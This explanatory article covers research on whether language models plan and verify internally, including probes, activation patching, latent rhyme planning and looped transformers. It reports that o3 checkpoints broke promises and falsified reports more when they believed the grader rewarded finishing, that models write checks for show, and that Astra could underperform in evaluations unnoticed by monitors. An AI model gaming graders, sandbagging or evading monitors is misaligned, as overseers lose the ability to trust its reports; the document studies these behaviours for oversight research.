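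Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, in a programming task that it could complete only by breaking the promise. The team tested an early and a late checkpoint from a capabilities-focused training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
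|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint kept its promises 91% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. That result alone would have made it seem trustworthy. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports, showed the same pattern.

The team also tested harmless preferences, such as single or double quotation marks in code. Across 14 programming tests, as training went on, the models increasingly followed the grader's preference when it conflicted with users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional European law. Their behaviour changed much less when the conflict didn't involve the grader, so the later models weren't just more responsive to whatever they had read. To check the method, the team trained versions of another model to satisfy a known authority, and the method correctly identified that authority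 in most cases.

These checkpoints aren't the o3 that OpenAI released, and they come from a single training run. The rise was smaller and less certain on two of the four main programming tests. Still, training that explicitly encouraged cheating on tests had a similar effect on other models. The average shift towards the grader's preferred style rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5.

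Højmark and colleagues' results suggest when a model might include a check mainly for the grader to see, although their study wasn't about how models check their work. A marking program that reads only the final answer gives no direct reward for looking careful. When a person or another model grades the text, however, a line such as "I verified this" may raise the score whether or not the model verified anything. Guo, Yang and colleagues avoided model-based graders for reasoning tasks because models learn to exploit them. Tang and colleagues switched to one for harder problems, but it judged only whether the answer was correct. Opus 4.8 speculated about graders during its training, so the concern isn't limited to o3.

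A developer could test this with the same method, training one copy of a model on text saying that graders reward visible verification and another on text saying that graders look only at the result. The developer would then give both copies problems with planted errors. If the first copy writes more checks but catches no more of the errors, the extra checks are for show.

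## Measurements inside the network

A reader can't tell from the text whether a check affected the model's answer, because the model may have computed the answer before writing the check. Someone with access to the network can look for signs of this in the activations, the long lists of numbers that each layer produces at every token and the next layer takes as input. Anything the model has computed but not yet written has to be in those numbers.

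A probe is a small classifier that reads information from activations. To build one, a researcher records the activations from many solutions, labels each solution with the answer the model ended up giving, and trains the classifier to predict the label. The simplest kind multiplies the activations h by a table of learned weights W, adds constants b and converts the results into probabilities:

probability of each answer = softmax(Wh + b)

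If the probe can predict the model's final answer to new questions from activations early in the reasoning, those activations contained information about that answer before the model wrote it.

Researchers can test much the same thing without a classifier by forcing an early answer. They cut the reasoning off partway, add an instruction to answer now, and read the probability the model assigns to each option.

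In an intervention, the researcher changes the activations during a run and observes the effect on the output. Common changes are setting some activations to zero, adding a direction associated with a concept (steering), and copying in activations from a run on a different prompt (patching).

### Information that a model holds but doesn't use

A successful probe doesn't show that the model uses the information the probe finds. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, give the example of a model that only writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could predict its output many tokens ahead, but the model doesn't need to plan.

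In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) used probes and patching on the same models and found a real case of planning. The models had to complete a rhyming couplet. After "She felt a sudden sense of fright," a model might write "and hoped that dawn would end the night." The researchers trained probes to predict the last word of the second line from the activations at the line break, about eight tokens earlier. In the largest Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models they tested, these probes did clearly better than probes on the first word of the new line. In ordinary text, probes looking eight tokens ahead did no better than guessing from word frequencies.

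The researchers then replaced the activations at the line break with those from a couplet with a different rhyme. Gemma-3-27B switched to the other rhyme in up to 63% of its completions, though that figure comes from only five pairs of prompts and has a 95% interval of 48% to 78%. Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B almost never switched, although they did so readily when the researchers replaced the activations at the last word of the first line instead. The rhyme could be read from the activations at the line break in all three models, but only Gemma used it there. In the other two, those activations may just reflect the word before the line break.

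Interventions can mislead too. If a model holds the same information in two places, changing one may have no effect because the other remains. A strong intervention can also garble the text, in which case the loss of a particular word is weak evidence of planning.

### Choosing "an" before "accountant"

Consider the unfinished sentence "Someone who handles financial records is". A model that is going to write "accountant" must first write "an", so it has to take the noun into account before writing it. Hanna and Ameisen use such sentences to test for latent plans. By their definition, a model has a latent plan if an internal representation of a later word meets two conditions:

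1. It causes the model to write that word, at some point after the next token (forward planning).
2. It causes the model to write preceding words that suit it (backward planning).

The second condition excludes many cases in which a model merely represents a word in advance. In "The capital of Texas is Austin", a model may represent Austin as soon as it reads "Texas". But the next word would be "is" whatever the capital was, so the representation of Austin probably plays no part in producing "is".

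The researchers studied five Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They used transcoders, auxiliary networks that translate part of a layer's computation into a large set of features. Most features are zero at any moment, and each ideally represents one concept. In the 14-billion-parameter model, features for "accountant" were active at the word "is". These activated features that promote "an", which the model then wrote.

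To test whether the features mattered, the researchers set them to zero in examples a model had got right, which made "an" less likely. In examples it had got wrong, they multiplied the features by five, which made "an" much more likely. Boosting randomly chosen features didn't help. For nouns that take "a", neither change had much effect, presumably because "a" is the more common article and a model can write it by default.

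Two simpler explanations need to be ruled out. First, the "accountant" features might promote "an" directly because the words often occur together. But when the researchers froze all the other features so that only this direct influence remained, the effect was much weaker. Second, a model might treat "an accountant" as a single unit. The researchers also found planning in a second task where that is less plausible, "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there", which should continue with "is 1".

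| Model size | Nouns that take "an" | Features for the planned noun |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 1.7 billion | Always writes "a" | Seldom active |
| 4 and 8 billion | Sometimes right, more often at 8 billion | Far fewer active when the model fails than when it succeeds |
| 14 billion | More than 80% right | Many active whether it succeeds or fails |

All five models got more than 80% of the "a" nouns right, so a single score for both articles would have made the smallest models look better than they are. Models sometimes fail even when they have computed the later word. In the dogs task, models below 14 billion parameters could work out the number and still write "there are 1 dog".

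### Planning a whole line

The best-known evidence for a longer latent plan is Anthropic's 2025 study of Claude 3.5 Haiku. After the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" were already active at the line break. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed them, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit", changing the middle of the line as well as the end. The researchers could also make it end the line with "green", which doesn't rhyme. This meets both of Hanna and Ameisen's conditions, but Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), who describe the study in detail in *What's the Plan?*, point out that it rests on a few examples from one closed model, so outsiders can't reproduce it.

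A smaller model can solve the same task without a plan. In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) gave the carrot line to Gemma-2-2B, which continued with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." The features for "habit" affected the output only when the model was about to write that word, so the team concluded that the model had improvised.

The same small model does plan in some programming tasks. When asked for a program that calculates tetrahedral numbers, it normally uses the formula n(n + 1)(n + 2)/6. A feature for the "2" in the last bracket was active while the model was still reading the task. When the team suppressed that feature, the model wrote a recursive program, which failed the tests. Across the tasks the team examined, the model sometimes planned and sometimes improvised, and it could switch between the two from one token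 to the next.

Hanna and Ameisen found little planning when they gave Qwen3 models 985 opening lines to complete. The 14-billion-parameter model produced an exact rhyme about 60% of the time, but it mostly waited until near the end of the second line to retrieve the sound it needed. Features that detect the approaching line end then directed the network's attention back to the end of the first line, where it retrieved that sound.

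The researchers then replaced the features for one rhyme with those for another. The larger models produced the new rhyme up to about 40% of the time, so the first condition held. But the new middle of the line led into the new rhyme no better than the original middle did, which is weak evidence at best for the second condition. In a small minority of couplets, the researchers found features for a specific upcoming word, such as "night" before the model wrote "in the night". When they activated such features in prose, the larger models sometimes built a suitable phrase around the word.

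Maar and colleagues reached a more positive conclusion. They tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, including Qwen3 models, and found planning in all of them. For each pair of rhymes, they averaged the activations at the ends of lines with each rhyme, took the difference between the two averages, and added 1.5 times that difference to the model's activations at a single token. Gemma2 9B normally followed a line ending in "wing" with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When steered towards a different rhyme, it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

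To test whether the middle of a line prepared for its ending, the researchers removed a couplet's first line and the last word of its second, then had the model fill in the missing word. All 23 models produced the intended rhyme more often than chance would predict. Steering models towards a different noun as the answer to a question also changed the article before it from "a" to "an" or from "an" to "a".

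The two studies disagree about backward planning partly because they tested it differently. Hanna and Ameisen left the first line in the prompt, so the model could look up the rhyme there again, regardless of what the middle of the second line contained. Maar and colleagues removed the first line, so only the words of the second line could indicate the rhyme. Their test can detect weaker preparation, but its standard, a better-than-chance result, is easy to meet.

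Maar and colleagues changed the final rhyme, but this result is less informative because steering at the last word of the first line is much like changing that word. A model that looks back at the first line only when it has to write the rhyming word would switch rhymes too. Ma and Rui's results fit this explanation for Qwen and Llama. An effect from steering at the line break would be better evidence, but Maar and colleagues found a pronounced one only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B.

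These experiments give good evidence that a network can form a latent plan for a word or short phrase before writing it, while plans for a whole line of verse appear in some models and not in others. They don't show that a network has a hidden plan for a much longer job, such as a programming task of several hundred steps. For that, a model would probably need a stated plan or notes.

### Answers that are ready before the reasoning

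In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied how early in its reasoning a model has its final answer. They tested the large open reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B on two sets of multiple-choice questions. MMLU-Redux covers 57 subjects and mostly requires recall, while the science questions in GPQA Diamond usually require several steps of reasoning.

The team compared three ways to predict the final answer from an unfinished solution: a probe, a forced early answer, and a monitor. The monitor was another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which read the text so far and either named the answer the original model had committed to or replied "N/A". Ordinary probes on a single token did little better than chance, so the team used one that learns which earlier tokens to use. They trained it on MMLU questions, and it also worked on GPQA with no further training.

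On MMLU, the probe and the forced answers were highly accurate from the start, well before the monitor could find an answer in the text. On GPQA, all three began near chance and improved at similar rates. The team summarised the contrast with a gap measure:

gap = average of |slope of probe accuracy − slope of monitor accuracy|

Suppose the probe's accuracy rises steadily from 80% to 95% over a solution, while the monitor's rises from 20% to 90%. The slopes are 0.15 and 0.70, so the gap is 0.55. If both rise by the same amount, the gap is zero. These are the measured values.

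| Model | Questions | Probe against monitor | Forced answer against monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | MMLU (mostly recall) | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | GPQA (hard science) | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS | MMLU (mostly recall) | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS | GPQA (hard science) | 0.227 | 0.185 |

R1's gap was about 35 times as large on the recall questions as on the science questions, while GPT-OSS's was only about twice as large. GPT-OSS writes fewer steps, which makes its slopes noisier. A probe that stayed 20 points ahead of the monitor throughout would also have a gap of zero, so a gap near zero doesn't mean that the text reveals everything at once.

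Boppana and colleagues call text "performative" when the model is already confident of its answer but writes as if it were still working it out. In one example, R1 answered a four-option question about the meaning of the term "New World Order". From the first step, the probe assigned more than 90% confidence to the answer R1 eventually gave. R1 still wrote that it needed to recall the term, then went through all four options three times while the probe's confidence stayed the same.

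Part of the gap comes from the monitor's instructions. The monitor was allowed to reply "N/A" to keep it from relying on its own knowledge of the subject, so it could name an answer only once the text had indicated one. The probe might also have combined information that the model hadn't yet combined. The forced answers largely rule this out on MMLU, because there the model itself gave the answer early.

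Checking an answer can help even when a model's confidence in it is already fairly high, so the forced answers don't show that the remaining text was useless. In another example, R1 was asked what a line of code prints in Python 3. It considered each option, and the probe's confidence in one rose to 90%, but that option was right only for Python 2. At step 38, R1 identified the difference between the versions, and both the text and the probe moved to another answer. Stopping R1 when the probe reached 90% would have produced the wrong answer.

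The team tested this kind of early stopping on both sets. On MMLU, stopping R1 once the probe's confidence reached 95% saved 68% of the tokens and kept 97% of the original accuracy. On GPQA, an 80% threshold saved half the tokens and also kept 97%. As with stopping at the first written answer, saving tokens lowered accuracy. At 97% of its original accuracy, a model that would have scored 90% would score 87.3%, so its errors would rise from 10% to 12.7%.

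Model size also mattered. On MMLU, the probe could read the final answer earlier in the full R1, which has 671 billion parameters, than in smaller models trained on its output. In the smallest model, which has 1.5 billion parameters, the probe began near chance and improved sharply only in the second half of the text. A stronger model has more of the answers from the start, so a larger share of its text comes after that point. Today's leading models would probably show a larger gap on GPQA than R1 did, because those questions are easier for them.

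#### When the text changes course

If "wait" and similar phrases were only a performance, they should be as common when the model is certain as when it isn't. Boppana and colleagues had the monitor label reconsiderations, backtracking and sudden realisations in R1's MMLU solutions. They then separated out the 215 of 522 solutions in which the probe's confidence stayed at 90% or more throughout.

These confident solutions contained 2.0 changes of course per 100 steps, compared with 4.5 in the others, so such changes do tend to accompany real uncertainty. But the abstract's claim that they occur "almost exclusively" in solutions with large shifts in belief is too strong, because the confident solutions still changed course at 44% of the rate of the others. Some of those changes may be the stylistic habit seen in the training experiments.

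The link was weaker for single steps. The team looked for jumps of at least 20 percentage points in the probe's leading answer and counted how often the model reconsidered within the next ten steps. On MMLU, R1 reconsidered twice as often after a jump, but this pattern disappeared on GPQA. In GPT-OSS, the text tended to change before the probe did, which might mean that writing the doubt helped produce it. The results also changed substantially with the size of the jump and the number of steps, so they don't establish whether the text or the probe changes first.

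### Does a model register that its answer is right?

Boppana and colleagues trained the probes in *Reasoning Theater* to predict which answer the model would give, right or wrong. Other probes predict whether the answer is correct. The paper cites Zhang and colleagues (2025), who used probes to study self-verification; Afzal and colleagues (2025), who reported that before a model finishes reasoning, its activations contain information about whether the reasoning will succeed; and Ashok and May (2026), who used probes to predict a model's later behaviour.

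A probe like this could provide a hit rate and a false-alarm rate for a check that the model never writes down. But it could do well just by recognising hard questions. If the model gets 95 of 100 easy questions right and 45 of 100 hard ones, a probe that flags every hard question catches 55 of the 60 wrong answers, a hit rate of 92%, although it has no information about any particular answer. Its false-alarm rate is 32%, because it also flags 45 of the 140 right answers.

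A better test uses many attempts at the same question. If the model gets half of them right, the question's difficulty can't explain which ones, so a probe that separates right attempts from wrong ones is detecting something specific to the attempt. The researcher also has to check for surface clues, such as wrong attempts being longer.

A specific signal counts as a check only if the model acts on it. A researcher could test this by strengthening or weakening the signal and seeing whether the model revises its answer more or less often. If nothing changes, the information is present but the model doesn't use it, as with the rhyme at the line break in Qwen3-32B. A developer could still use the signal by having the surrounding software ask for another attempt whenever the probe predicts an error, but the gain would then come from that software.

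### Loops that write nothing

Interest in such measurements grew in 2026 because several developers released models with recurrent depth, also called looped transformers. These models run the same layers more than once before producing each token. Raschka, who writes books on building language models, explains the technique with Nanbeige4.2-3B, an open model from July. It runs its whole stack of 22 layers twice for every token, so the computation is as deep as in an ordinary network with 44 layers, but the model stores the weights of only 22.

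Two larger releases followed within days of each other in November. Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling 2 Mini* (2026) says its model runs the middle layers three times per token. Z.ai, a Chinese developer, built its flagship GLM-5.4 similarly. The company says this "gives us a deeper network without increasing the parameter count" (quoted in Willison, 2026, *GLM-5.4*). Z.ai also says the 750-billion-parameter model matches the intelligence of models with 2 to 3 trillion parameters, but Maier (2026), in *GLM-5.4 Runs Its Middle Layers Twice*, notes that the release contains no benchmark scores for the model itself.

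The evidence about OpenAI's Astra is less direct. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had used recurrent depth in part of the model's architecture. The story came from The Information, a technology news site. Astra makes limited use of the technique, according to the TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026). Raschka thinks the report is very likely true but notes that OpenAI hasn't confirmed it.

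OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra, when instructed to underperform in evaluations, could do so without its monitors noticing. The company found no sign of messages hidden inside ordinary-looking text, and thinks the risk of evasion may largely be limited to tasks that need little reasoning. The overview doesn't mention recurrent depth among its findings on Astra's lower monitorability, so readers can't assume that it caused the decline. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that monitorability was getting worse "for reasons not contingent on architecture changes". He also said that the depth of computation in OpenAI's current models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

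Running every layer twice adds far fewer sequential steps than writing out reasoning can. A 100-layer network can do 100 sequential steps before it writes a token, or 200 with two passes through its layers. If it writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning, it can do up to 100,000 steps. Two or three passes is still a fixed number, so the limits that Merrill and Sabharwal proved for transformers without intermediate steps also apply here.

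Critics worry more about where the technique could lead. Buck Shlegeris, head of the research group Redwood Research, wrote that OpenAI could massively increase the recurrence if it pushed the method further. His colleague Ryan Greenblatt fears models that reason almost entirely without text. With hundreds of passes per token, the calculation above would give a very different result.

So far, loops haven't consistently shortened the text that models write. Thinking Machines Lab says loops let Inkling 2 Mini reach the right answer in fewer tokens. But Artificial Analysis' *Thinking Machines has released Inkling 2 Mini, an open weights looped transformer* (2026) found that the model used about 38% more output tokens than Qwen3.8 27B for the same overall score, though about 2.8 times less computation. The two models differ in much more than their loops, so this isn't a controlled comparison.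 Raschka describes an experiment in which a related design shortened a small model's reasoning without reducing accuracy, but the effect vanished after instruction tuning.

A model's reasoning can also be shorter because the model is more capable. Raschka gives this explanation for why OpenAI's small GPT-5.6 Luna uses about 80% more tokens than Sol to reach the same performance.

Looping, or running the same layers again, seems to help with reasoning more than with knowledge. In one study that Raschka summarises, it barely changed how much information a model could store but improved its performance on multi-step maths problems. If that holds for larger models, some of the planning and checking that a model once had to write out could happen inside the network, between tokens.

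### Which tests still work

| Kind of test | What happens when a model writes less of its reasoning |
|---|---|
| New or altered problems, full proofs, planted flaws | They work as before, because the tester marks only the result |
| Equal-compute baseline | It works if the tester counts computation instead of tokens |
| Training copies of a model on opposite beliefs about the grader | It works, because the tester compares behaviour |
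| Counting written checks, finding candidate answers, deleting checks | These miss everything the model didn't write |
| Forced early answers | They show how much the model can do before it writes anything |
| Probes and interventions | They work for anyone with access to the weights, but a looped model needs a separate measurement for each pass |

Raschka describes a looped 3.5-billion-parameter model that compares its next-token predictions after successive passes and stops looping when they barely differ. Researchers could use the same comparison, which an ordinary transformer doesn't allow, to measure self-correction that the model doesn't write out. They would count how often a later pass corrects a wrong prediction and how often it makes a right one wrong. These counts would cover only one token at a time, though, and a mistake in an argument may not show up in any single token.

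Outsiders can try this on Inkling 2 Mini because its weights are public. Z.ai says it will release GLM-5.4's weights after it finishes its safety work.

Existing methods can't yet test a claim about planning and checking on real work. The probes in *Reasoning Theater* choose among four options, but a program or a contract has no fixed set of options to choose from. Transcoders have to be trained separately for every model, and few exist for large open models. Nearly all the published experiments on latent plans used open models of at most 70 billion parameters, and the main exception, Claude 3.5 Haiku, is now several generations old.

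The leading commercial models can be examined internally only by their developers and those the developers give access to. Anthropic did this when it suppressed Opus 4.8's internal signs of recognising a test. OpenAI concluded from its results on Astra that developers need ways to audit a model beyond reading its chain of thought.
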